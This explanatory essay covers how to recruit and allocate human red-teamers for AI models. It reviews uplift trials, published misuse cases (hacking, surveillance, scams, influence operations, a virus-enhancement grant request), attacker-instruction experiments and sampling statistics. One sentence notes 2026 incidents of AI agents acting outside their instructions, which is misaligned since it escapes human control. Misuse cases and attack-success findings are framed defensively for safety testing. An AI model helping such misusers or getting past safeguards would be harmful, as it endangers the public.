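There is little direct evidence about trained people. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, but the experts used a more permissive model, and RAND's additional teams had no comparison group. None of these trials compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without a model, so an effect there has not been demonstrated mostly because it has not been tested. A developer can reasonably test beginners to learn whether a model newly enables them, but estimating the total added risk also requires at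 least a rough separate estimate for trained people.

### How the results age

Findings of no uplift go out of date faster than findings of uplift. If a model helped novices in 2025, a better one will probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards are stronger. But a finding of no uplift can quickly stop being true for newer models when success depends on several steps. In the five-step example, raising a novice's chance at each step from 50% to 80% would raise the completion rate from 3% to 33%. The small lead that model users had at nearly every step of the laboratory trial could be an early sign of a larger effect on the completion rate.

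Every model in that trial was more than a year old by November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle badly written prompts much better, which should help novices in particular because they write more of them.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now run some specialised design tools with little supervision, which lets more people use those tools. The same agents let experts test many more designs. Better models could therefore increase uplift for both novices and experts, and a trial from 2025 can't show which group's uplift has risen more.

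An internet-only comparison group also becomes less representative over time. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results to create one, and fewer people search without them each year. A developer deciding whether to release a new model could instead compare it with the models already available. That would measure the risk the release adds, but each release in a series could look harmless while the total risk grew.

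Researchers can update part of a trial without recruiting anyone by taking the questions that novices asked in 2025 from the old transcripts, giving them to a new model, and counting how many answers have improved. They cannot tell whether those novices would have followed the better advice, or what they would have asked next.

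## Recorded misusers compared with recruited testers

Most participants in Amazon's study planned an attack while playing a fictional loner with $7,500. AI companies have records of real misusers because they investigate suspicious accounts, and they publish some of these cases in threat reports. The reports are the closest thing to a list of threat actors, but they include only people whom a company caught and chose to write about.

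### Who appears in the reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Excluding cases of rival companies copying Anthropic's models, it describes 37 cases: ten of surveillance, nine of covert political influence, six of hacking, six related to conventional weapons, five of biology research and one of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven cases, including four influence operations and two scams. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) focuses on criminals and on hackers linked to China, North Korea and Russia.

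The table groups some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases by type of actor and lists the closest match to each type among the people red teams usually recruit.

| Actor | Country or language | Apparent skill | Aim | Closest usual recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked spies | Russian | high | government and military secrets | security professionals |
| Student hackers | China | trained, early in their careers | data from companies and governments | computing students |
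| Extortionists | French, among others | mixed | money | security professionals |
| Lone activist | French | a programmer with much help from AI | exposing members of a political movement | security professionals |
| Police and security officials | China, Iran | from clerical work to programming | watching dissidents | none evident |
| Influence-for-hire firms | France, Turkey | marketing | deceiving the public for clients | misinformation researchers |
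| Scam workers | Cambodia; Chinese and Indonesian | little technical skill | money | crowdworkers, loosely |
| Virologists | withheld | expert | state-backed research | biologists |
| Weapons engineers | Yemen, Russia, China | specialist | rockets, drones and targeting | none evident |

The largest set of records covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored each account's risk and found that the user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. Taken at face value, this favours recruiting testers with a wide range of skill.

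However, the way accounts entered the data could have weakened the correlation. Suppose there are 400 misusers, half of them skilled, and half of each skill group is dangerous, so skill and danger are unrelated. If the company overlooks the 100 who are neither skilled nor dangerous, all the unskilled misusers in its records are dangerous, but only half of the skilled ones are. The correlation in the records is then −0.5 instead of zero. Real selection is less extreme, but the correlation between skill and danger among all misusers may well be stronger than 0.28.

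Four-fifths of the 832 recorded misusers had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 typed into a chat window and made no attacks involving code, so they would need different tools to resemble these hackers.

### Students, a consultant, scam workers and virologists

Anthropic traced one hacking group to the Chinese province of Hunan and identified two members as computing undergraduates. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organizations and took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' home addresses from a government agency. A red team could find testers with backgrounds much like these two students' at almost any university.

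The recruit and the attacker may sometimes be the same person. One extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, from two companies that the extortionist had also broken into.

A consultant in Mali, who probably worked with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures. Red teams can easily hire software engineers, but an engineer told to act like a cybercriminal would probably never think of making this request, because the customer was a government.

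OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia whose workers posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers. The workers may have contacted hundreds of targets, and some may have been victims themselves. The network used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Someone who owes the network money has a stronger reason to keep trying after a few refusals than a paid tester, who can stop.

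In May 2026, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The research was planned for a military institute, but similar work could help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. Such people are hard to classify as threat actors. A biologist who plays a terrorist represents them poorly, because a researcher who believes the work is legitimate will describe it that way.

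### Actors with no evident stand-in

Scam networks divide the work. One that OpenAI disrupted had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff. The network used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and some of its users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

A Chinese app studio organised fraud on a larger scale, running more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas outnumbered real people by about three to one. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and the studio paid gig workers to make the video calls that persuaded users the apps were genuine. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

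Crowdworkers are fairly similar to those gig workers, since both do small paid tasks online. But a crowdworker who tests alone sees only one part of such an operation. If a failure appears only when several people combine their work, testers working alone will not find it, however many there are. RAND put people in teams to plan biological attacks, and a developer could do the same for fraud.

Organised groups also mix languages. The operators described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for comments in English, posing as Americans. The governments' joint test examined ten languages one at a time. Testing instructions in each language with replies in each of the others would take 90 combinations, so a developer would have to choose the pairs that real groups use.

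None of Anthropic's 37 cases involves someone abusing a person they know, such as a man tracking a former partner. This is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare. Investigators might miss the man because he may act alone, ask for little and sound like someone who needs help with a family phone. Even if they noticed him, they might not think his case remarkable enough to publish alongside cases of state espionage.

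Insiders, who misuse access their employer gave them, are also hard to find in these reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites earlier work to argue that most AI experts overlook them. An insider's request to export customer records can be identical to an honest colleague's. Yet insiders may be among the easiest threat actors to imitate. A developer could hire accountants and system administrators, give them the access they would have at work, and ask them to steal from a mock company.

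In several incidents in 2026, AI agents themselves acted outside their instructions. No human roster samples that type of actor.

### Why the reports are a flawed frame

A misuser appears in a threat report only if the company detects the misuse and then decides to publish the case. If there are $N_g$ misusers of type $g$, the company detects each with probability $d_g$, and it publishes a detected case with probability $q_g$, then

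$$\text{expected published cases of type } g = N_g\, d_g\, q_g$$

Suppose a service has 900 careless misusers and 100 careful ones. The company detects half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, so careful misusers account for 5 of 455 detections, or about 1%. It then publishes 1% of the detected careless cases and 40% of the detected careful ones, because the careful ones are more interesting. The published report would contain, on average, 4.5 careless cases and 2 careful ones, so careful misusers would make up 31% of the report but only 10% of the population. Detection and publication can bias the record in opposite directions, and readers can't tell which bias is larger.

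Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. Only one of the 37 is classed as fraud, whereas Anthropic (2025) listed four in its August report. This difference is poor evidence that fraud has declined. In October, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reported networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and the company was still disrupting scams in 2026.

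Detection depends partly on whom other organizations are watching. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources among the ways the company finds cases, alongside its own tools and enforcement team. WhatsApp supplied the lead on the Cambodian network, and a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner supplied one on propaganda in the Central African Republic. AI companies are unlikely to get tips from such organizations about a man who is stalking his former wife.

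A user's location can also affect whether their misuse is recorded. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) probably came from China. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so investigators have an extra reason to look at accounts that appear to be Chinese, though much misuse may also come from there. In biology, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search would not have included a scientist doing similar work at an American university.

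Changes in detection can also look like changes in the population. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second, but they note that better detection may explain part of the increase.

The people in the records are hard to count because an account does not always correspond to one person. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, while a single account in one of the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A developer that drew accounts at random would have 29 chances to select the person in Bangladesh and would count all the customers as one person.

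Each company mainly sees misuse of its own service. OpenAI reports that its model refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The campaign apparently went ahead without the model. OpenAI learned this because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group has a wider view because it also draws on investigations of break-ins. It described criminals who had probably used an AI model to find a new security flaw, though it did not believe the model was Google's Gemini.

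When people download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, the developer has no such records. The Malian surveillance system runs on local models, so Anthropic could see the consultant who built it but not the officers who use it, and banning the consultant's account did not stop the system. If careful misusers prefer local models, they will be underrepresented in the companies' records however good detection becomes.

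Companies also have an interest in which cases they publish. The two campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report attacked American data centres and technology policy, and accounts connected to one of them spread false claims about OpenAI itself. Most of the posts OpenAI identified attracted little or no attention. The cases may be genuine, but a company that depends on data centres would have a particular reason to publicise them.

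These flaws matter less for identifying types of misuser than for estimating how common each type is. One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of actor exists and that a red team should consider it. But a developer shouldn't make 40% of its testers Chinese speakers because four of the ten cases in one report probably came from China, or leave out abusive partners because none of Anthropic's 37 cases involves one.

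### Possible stand-ins

For scams and influence campaigns, salespeople and marketers may be better stand-ins for the real operators than security professionals are. OpenAI compared one scam's workflow to a sales programme that contacts strangers. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, and found a Kenyan operator using the same template for political posts and retail brands. Salespeople and marketers are easy to recruit and already know how to run a campaign, though they may not know how a criminal adapts after losing an account.

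Former offenders have made choices that other testers can only imagine. However, many of those willing to help will have been caught by the police, and they may differ from offenders still at large. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left fraud in 2021, for example, never used ChatGPT to commit it.

Victims' advocates probably know more than anyone else on a red team about how people abuse their partners. They could suggest harms that no threat report mentions and judge whether a model's reply would help an abuser. But they mostly see what happened to the victim, not what the abuser typed, and they know only the victims who sought help.

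Investigators and threat analysts have seen many cases, though often through the same flawed frame. Some evidence suggests that their usual rules of thumb are unreliable. Guru and colleagues found that risk correlated only weakly with technical skill and with the number of attack techniques someone used (r = 0.27 for the number of techniques). This finding concerns how analysts rate attackers, which differs somewhat from predicting what attackers will do.

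Security experts may also expect too much ingenuity from attackers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations it described depended on an entirely new technique. A team of experts could therefore spend its time on sophisticated attacks and miss ordinary ones that work.

None of this directly measures how well a stand-in predicts an offender's choices. A developer could test that with its own unpublished cases by telling stand-ins an actor's aim and circumstances and checking whether they think of the actor's main request. The test would need many cases. If analysts thought of the request in 12 of 20 cases and former offenders did so in 8 of another 20, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 10 percentage points in favour of the former offenders to 50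 in favour of the analysts. Even a large test would show only how well stand-ins predict the requests of people the developer had caught.

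## Allocating and finding recruits

Most of the rosters described so far began with people who were easy to reach, such as crowdworkers, institute staff and students on mailing lists. A survey designer instead starts by stating whom the exercise is meant to represent. The designer then divides that population into strata, which are subgroups to sample separately, checks which lists reach each stratum, and finally decides how many people to recruit from each.

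To illustrate the procedure with invented figures, suppose a developer wants to test a chatbot for American adults. Of its users, 90% write in English, 9% in Spanish and 1% in Haitian Creole. The chatbot fails in 1% of the English conversations, 5% of the Spanish ones and 20% of the Haitian Creole ones.

Strata are useful if the model fails more often or more severely in some than in others, and if recruiters can tell who belongs to each. Language and age usually meet both conditions. In a test of biological uplift, the testers' training would matter more. A developer can't stratify by every characteristic at once. Ten languages, four age groups and two levels of education make 80 strata, so 200 testers would average only 2.5 per stratum. It is better to combine only characteristics that probably interact, such as language and age if older speakers of a language write it differently.

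The developer then compares each possible frame with the list of strata. A crowdwork site might have thousands of English speakers, some Spanish speakers and nobody who writes Haitian Creole. Recruiting through Haitian churches and community centres would reach many people who write Haitian Creole but few in the other strata. The developer's own account list covers all three strata but omits people who use the chatbot without an account.

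### Combining incomplete frames

Survey statisticians often recruit from several incomplete frames at once. In *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, Lohr (2021) describes a 1997 survey of American families that faced a problem much like the developer's. Telephone interviews were cheap, but about 20% of families in poverty had no telephone. The organizers therefore visited a second sample of homes and, in that sample, gave the full interview only to households without a telephone. These households made up 1,488 of the 44,461 interviewed, but including them raised the estimated share of children in low-income households by about 3.6 percentage points.

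Interviewing only households without a telephone also ensured that nobody could enter the survey through both frames. A developer could do the same by asking people at a community centre whether they have an account on the crowdwork site, and turning away those who do. If the developer keeps them, it has to correct for their extra chance of selection. Someone with a 1 in 100 chance of selection through the site and a 1 in 10 chance through the centre has a combined chance of 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or 10.9%, and should therefore represent about nine people in an estimate. A search for new failures doesn't need this correction, because finding the same failure twice does no harm.

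Some populations need three or more frames. *Sample Design Options for a Survey of Homelessness in Canada* recommends separate frames for people in shelters, people who use other services and people on the street, and says some people are likely to appear in more than one. A developer looking for adults who have recovered from a mental-health crisis could combine frames from clinics, helplines and support groups.

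A group may still be missing from every frame. If a complete frame would cost too much, Lohr (2025), in *Multiple frame methods for combining data sources*, suggests redefining the target population as the people the frames cover and limiting conclusions to them. The chatbot's developer would report testing with English and Spanish speakers and make no claim about anyone else. Limiting conclusions this way adds no expense and would improve many safety reports.

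### Recruiting through acquaintances

Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, calls a population hidden when it has no sampling frame and its members could be in danger if they admitted to belonging. Heckathorn proposed recruiting such people through their acquaintances. Researchers give numbered coupons to a few members they already know, who pass them on to other members. They pay people for taking part and for each coupon that brings in someone new. The new recruits get coupons too, and the numbers show who recruited whom.

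People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon. Researchers therefore ask each recruit how many other members they know, $d_i$, and give well-connected people less weight. If $y_i$ is the result for recruit $i$, the usual estimate is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

Suppose a chatbot fails three of 30 recruits who know 20 members each, and three of ten recruits who know five members each. The unweighted failure rate is 6 in 40, or 15%. Weighting each recruit by the inverse of the number of members they know gives (3/20 + 3/5) / (30/20 + 10/5), or 21%. The weighted rate is higher because isolated people are harder to recruit and the chatbot fails them more often.

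The estimate is approximately unbiased if the members form one connected network, pass coupons to acquaintances at random and count their acquaintances correctly. These conditions are hard to check, and *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling* acknowledges that the data depend on a social network the researcher doesn't control. For discovery, the developer needs only the recruits, not the weights, so the method should work for speakers of a small language or for people whose chatbots had reinforced their delusions, as long as they know one another.

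Respondent-driven sampling can work even when the people being recruited break the law. *Effectiveness of respondent-driven sampling for recruiting drug users in New York City* (2006) describes a pilot study based on the idea that drug users are better than outreach workers at finding other drug users. But drug users know one another through buying drugs and sharing equipment, and a health researcher offers them money at little risk.

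Recruiting through coupons is harder with the threat actors who worry AI developers. A lone attacker has nobody to give a coupon to. A fraudster who hands one to a colleague could look like an informer, and paying for each recruit would tempt people to bring friends who only claim to be criminals. Even a successfully recruited attacker who depends on a jailbreak would have good reason to hide it from the company that would block it. Developers therefore have to use stand-ins for this population.

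### Dividing testers to estimate a failure rate

Once every stratum has a frame, the developer can divide up the testers. Copying the population's proportions seems natural, but it is not the most precise way to estimate an overall failure rate. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, gave statisticians the standard rule, although Kadane, in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, reports that others had anticipated it, the earliest in 1883. Let $s_g$ be the share of users in stratum $g$, $\sigma_g$ the standard deviation of results there and $c_g$ the cost of one tester. The number of testers should then be proportional to

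$$n_g \propto \frac{s_g\,\sigma_g}{\sqrt{c_g}}$$

A stratum needs more testers if it is large, because its average counts for more in the total, or if its results vary widely, because a few testers would give an unreliable average. When each tester holds one conversation, which either fails or doesn't, a stratum with failure rate $r$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$. For the chatbot, that is 0.099 in English, 0.218 in Spanish and 0.4 in Haitian Creole. Multiplying each standard deviation by the stratum's share gives 0.0896, 0.0196 and 0.0040, so 200 testers at equal cost divide into about 158, 35 and 7. Dividing them in proportion to size would give 180, 18 and 2.

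If Haitian Creole speakers cost four times as much to recruit, the rule halves their number relative to the others, and the same budget would pay for only about three of them.

This refinement improves precision only slightly. The true failure rate is 1.55%, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.80 percentage points with Neyman's allocation and 0.86 with proportional allocation. A proportional roster would need about 231 testers to match the precision of 200 under Neyman's allocation. Both margins of error are about as large as the rate itself, so a developer who wants a precise figure needs many more conversations, whichever allocation it uses.

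A test on a real model found similarly modest gains. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divided exam-style questions into strata and compared several allocations with simple random sampling. Equal and proportional allocation each cut mean squared error by about 9%, and an approximation of Neyman's rule cut it by about 16%.

Neyman's rule also requires the failure rates that the exercise is meant to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates the standard deviations from an initial check of ten results in each stratum. Ten is very few when failures are rare. In the chatbot example, there is a 54% chance that such a pilot finds no failure in either English or Spanish. The developer would then treat the two as equally variable and end up close to the proportional allocation, which would do little harm.

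A more serious mistake is to conclude that a stratum has no variation, because Neyman's rule then allocates no recruits to it. The method in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* avoids this by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot's results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a related case where the rule assigns no labels to prompts that an automatic judge is certain about. Using half of the labels on randomly chosen prompts prevents this, but it can take nearly twice as many labels as the best design. *TS-Neyman* (2026) recommends a minimum number of observations in every stratum, which is simpler and probably enough for most red teams.

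### Dividing testers to find failures

Many red-teamers would object that they are searching and have no interest in estimating a rate. This is a good reason to reject Neyman's rule, but a search also has a best way to divide effort among strata. The US Navy studied this problem in the 1940s, when it had to decide where to look for submarines and downed pilots.

Suppose each stratum has one failure that only its members can trigger. Let $p_g$ be the chance that one tester from stratum $g$ finds it, and $v_g$ its severity. If testers work independently, the expected severity of the failures that everyone misses is

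$$M = \sum_g v_g (1-p_g)^{n_g}$$

Adding a tester to a stratum that already has $n_g$ testers reduces $M$ by $v_g\,p_g(1-p_g)^{n_g}$, the severity of the failure multiplied by the chance that the first $n_g$ testers miss it and the next one finds it. The developer should add each new tester to the stratum where this reduction, divided by the cost of a tester, is largest. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, proved that a rule of this form is optimal for finding an object hidden in one of several boxes when a searcher may look in the right box and still miss the object.

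Kadane later showed that the same procedure gives the best allocation for a survey. After placing one person in each stratum, the designer gives each new place to the stratum where it reduces the variance most per unit of cost. A developer can therefore use one procedure for both aims and change only the measure of benefit.

Suppose the chatbot has three equally serious failures, one each in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. Each English speaker has a 0.05 chance of finding the English failure, each Spanish speaker a 0.10 chance of finding the Spanish one, and each Haitian Creole speaker a 0.20 chance of finding the Haitian Creole one. Under the rule, the first four places go to Haitian Creole speakers, which reduces the benefit of adding another from 0.20 to 0.08. The fifth goes to a Spanish speaker. The first 60 places go to 27 English speakers, 20 Spanish speakers and 13 Haitian Creole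 speakers. Together, they miss an average of 0.43 failures out of three.

| Basis for the split | English | Spanish | Haitian Creole | Failures missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rule | 27 | 20 | 13 | 0.43 |
| Equal numbers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.49 |
| Neyman's proportions, from above | 48 | 10 | 2 | 1.07 |
| Population size | 54 | 5 | 1 | 1.45 |

The population-based split does badly because it assigns 54 people to find the failure in English, when far fewer would provide most of the benefit, and only one to find the failure in Haitian Creole. Shares of users affect the discovery rule only if the developer counts a failure that affects more people as more severe.

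A search roster can also produce an estimate if the developer weights each language by its share of users. With the roster split into 27, 20 and 13 testers, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the best survey roster of 60. Neither is precise enough for a rate of 1.55%, so a developer with only 60 testers should probably plan for discovery.

With few testers, the discovery rule can leave a stratum empty. In this example, English gets nobody until the fifteenth place. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, describes the same feature in the Navy's models, where a region gets no search effort until its value passes a threshold. This is a reason for a red team to set a minimum number of testers for each stratum, especially when the chances of success are guesses.

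### Unequal severity and guessed chances

Severity affects the split most when the serious failure is hard to find. If the failure in Haitian Creole is ten times as serious as each of the others, the best split of 60 recruits becomes 21, 17 and 22. If the failure in English is the serious one, the best split becomes 46, 7 and 7, because English speakers find their failure so rarely that adding more of them remains useful for much longer.

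The developer must guess $p_g$, because nobody knows the chance of finding an undiscovered failure. The result is not very sensitive to errors in this guess. A developer who had no idea which failure was easiest to find would choose equal numbers and miss 0.49 failures on average. One who had the chances backwards would choose 13, 20 and 27 and miss 0.64, still less than half as many as with the population-based split. Assuming that a group has nothing to find does more harm. A developer who left out Haitian Creole and divided the 60 places optimally between the other two languages would miss 1.24.

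Using a single best guess can still make a roster look better than it is. Suppose the chance that a Haitian Creole speaker finds the failure is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, which averages 0.20. Thirteen such testers would then have a 39% chance of missing the failure, compared with 5% if the chance were known to be 0.20. This higher risk doesn't justify recruiting more Haitian Creole speakers, because if 13 of them have found nothing, the true chance is probably 0.02, and an additional English speaker would be more useful.

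A developer can also adjust its allocation as results come in. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, studied how to find as many dangerous faults as possible in a power network by choosing repeatedly among several sources of suggestions. Their method estimates how much remains to be found in each source, adds a bonus for sources it has seldom used, and picks the source with the highest total. They proved that taking equal turns is slower in the long run unless all the sources hold the same number of faults. Suppose faults make up 50%, 10% and 2% of three equally large sources, and the search continues until undiscovered faults make up less than 1% of each. By their formulas, equal turns would take about 1.7 times as long as the best order.

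Recruiting people takes weeks, so a red team could not choose its next tester after every conversation, but it could choose new testers after each phase of testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four phases and could have used the results of each to decide which languages needed more testers in the next.

All these calculations assume that no two groups can find the same failure. When groups overlap, always choosing the most promising source may no longer be best, though the loss may be slight. In an example from Bubeck and colleagues, this strategy finds an average of 1.40 faults in two tries, while a better plan finds 1.44. If testers share tricks, the benefit of each additional tester falls faster, and the developer should spread places more evenly across groups.

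### Quotas

An allocation becomes a quota when the organizers fix the number of testers in each stratum and let recruiters choose the individuals. If recruiters can fill the quotas, no stratum will be empty. A simple random sample of 200 users, by contrast, would have a 13% chance of including no Haitian Creole speakers.

Quotas do not control who fills the places in each group. A report on non-probability sampling by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, AAPOR (2013), describes how quota samples performed in two American presidential elections. In 1936, a magazine collected 2.3 million ballots and predicted the wrong winner, while George Gallup's quota sample predicted the right one. In 1948, the three leading pollsters all used quotas and predicted the wrong winner. Their interviewers had picked people who were somewhat more educated and better off than the rest of their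 quota groups, which biased the polls against Harry Truman.

A red team's recruiters would probably also choose the people who are easiest to reach. If asked for seven Haitian Creole speakers, they might hire seven university-educated translators, because translators are easy to find online and answer email. These testers would know the language but might not write like a recently arrived care worker. If the developer has a list of people in the stratum, it should choose from it at random. If it has no list, it can at least recruit through several channels and limit how many testers come from each.

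### Why weighting can't fill an empty stratum

AAPOR explains that weighting removes the bias from an unrepresentative sample if, within each group, a person's chance of taking part is unrelated to the result. Across at least eight studies of web surveys, such corrections generally removed only part of the bias.

The chatbot example shows why it fails completely for a group with no testers. The weighted estimate is

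$$0.90 \times r_{\text{English}} + 0.09 \times r_{\text{Spanish}} + 0.01 \times r_{\text{Creole}}$$

and if nobody tested in Haitian Creole, there is no value to put in the last term, however large the weight. A common method weights each person by the inverse of their chance of taking part, and someone outside every frame has a chance of zero, which has no inverse. Weighting methods therefore begin by assuming the problem away. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), for example, assumes that everyone in the population has a positive chance of appearing in the sample.

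Analysts often merge a group that has no recruits with a similar group. If the developer combined Haitian Creole with Spanish, it would estimate an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%, which is close to the true 1.55%. But it would also assume a 5% failure rate for Haitian Creole speakers, which is a quarter of their true rate.

Giving a range is more honest. The failure rate in Haitian Creole must be between 0 and 100%, so the overall rate must be between 1.35% and 2.35%, ignoring sampling error in the other two languages. This range is fairly narrow because the missing group is small. If the missing group were a tenth of users, the range would be ten points wide, and readers would see how little the developer knew.

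### What testers are told

Even a well-chosen group can give misleading results if the organizers brief its members differently. In an experiment with an automated attacker, Feffer and colleagues started from instructions that five organizations had written for human red-teamers, including those Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions.

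Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the topic. Attacks on one model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but 5.3% when they asked for steps to make the poison ricin, probably because the model has strong safeguards on that subject. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best across the five models. Changing the kind of harm had nearly as much effect on the odds of success as changing the model under attack.

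The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than one might expect from 22,500 attacks. Both features came with the original instructions, so the experiment compared five organizations' texts, which also differed in other ways. The attackers were also AI models, and people may pay less attention to instructions or interpret them more freely. The main patterns still held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker.

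If people respond in a similar way, the effect of instructions could easily be mistaken for an effect of recruitment. Suppose English-speaking testers get a briefing with examples and Haitian Creole speakers get a shortened translation without them. A seven-point difference caused by the briefing could hide an equally large weakness in the model's handling of Haitian Creole. The developer should therefore give every stratum equivalent instructions and have a native speaker check that the translation means the same as the original.

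Better instructions may be cheaper than more testers. The success rate was about one and a half times as high when instructions included examples. If examples raised a Spanish speaker's chance of finding the failure from 0.10 to 0.15, the probability that 20 testers all miss it would fall from 12% to 4%. Reaching 4% without examples would take 31 testers. But examples may lead everyone to try the same kind of attack, which would make testers less independent and could leave failures that nobody had thought of undiscovered. A developer could give examples to a randomly chosen half of the testers in each stratum and let the other half explore freely. Comparing the halves would show how much the examples affected the result.

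## Estimating what a roster has missed

The reports from a round of testing contain some evidence about what the roster missed. If testers keep reporting the same failures, they have probably found most of what people like them can find, but if nearly every report describes something new, many failures probably remain. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species they have missed in a forest, and software testers have adopted their formulas.

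### Failures reported only once

Suppose testers file 200 reports describing 60 different failures, of which 20 appear in only one report and 8 in exactly two. Real exercises can be about this size. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, 495 participants prepared 200 reports of flaws in an open language model, according to *To Err is AI* (2024).

Write $n$ for the number of reports, $f_1$ for the number of failures reported once and $f_2$ for the number reported twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new failure is

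$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{20}{200} = 10\%$$

To see why, imagine that a report picked at random from the 200 had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other report described the same failure, which is true of 20 of the 200. Alan Turing developed the estimate while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) says that Turing had a simple justification for it, but that Good later forgot the details.

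The estimate is rough with only 200 reports. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 16%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however easy or hard the failures are to find, but with 200 reports it allows an error of up to 36 percentage points in either direction.

The statistician Anne Chao used the same counts to derive a minimum for the number of failures nobody has reported, $f_0$:

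$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 25$$

Suppose the number of reports of failure $i$ in an exercise of this size follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_i$. The expected values of $f_0$, $f_1$ and $2f_2$ are then the sums over all failures of $e^{-\lambda_i}$, $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$ and $\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two, which gives the bound. The expected number of unseen failures equals the bound if all failures are equally easy to find and exceeds it otherwise.

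On these figures, the testers have found 60 of at least 85 failures, or at most about 71%. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) warns that dividing by Chao's minimum in this way can make a search look more complete than it is.

### When to stop

At a 10% chance per report, the developer can expect about ten more reports before the next new failure. The wait grows as testing continues. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, gives a formula for the expected number of new failures in $m$ more reports:

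$$f_0\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{f_1}{n f_0 + f_1}\right)^m\right]$$

If 25 failures remain, another 100 reports would reveal about eight of them, and the next 100 would reveal between five and six. A discovery curve plots the total number of failures found against the number of reports, and it flattens as reports accumulate. A developer could stop when the next batch of reports would cost more than the expected new failures are worth. Ecologists usually extrapolate only until the sample has doubled, which here means 200 more reports.

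Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, in which software tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image library for a week. After 12 hours, it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the code. It had seen 447 of those paths only once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was below one in a million. The time since the last discovery would have misled anyone using it to decide when to stop, because it was 18 minutes at 12 hours and only 31 seconds at 24 hours, when new paths were less likely.

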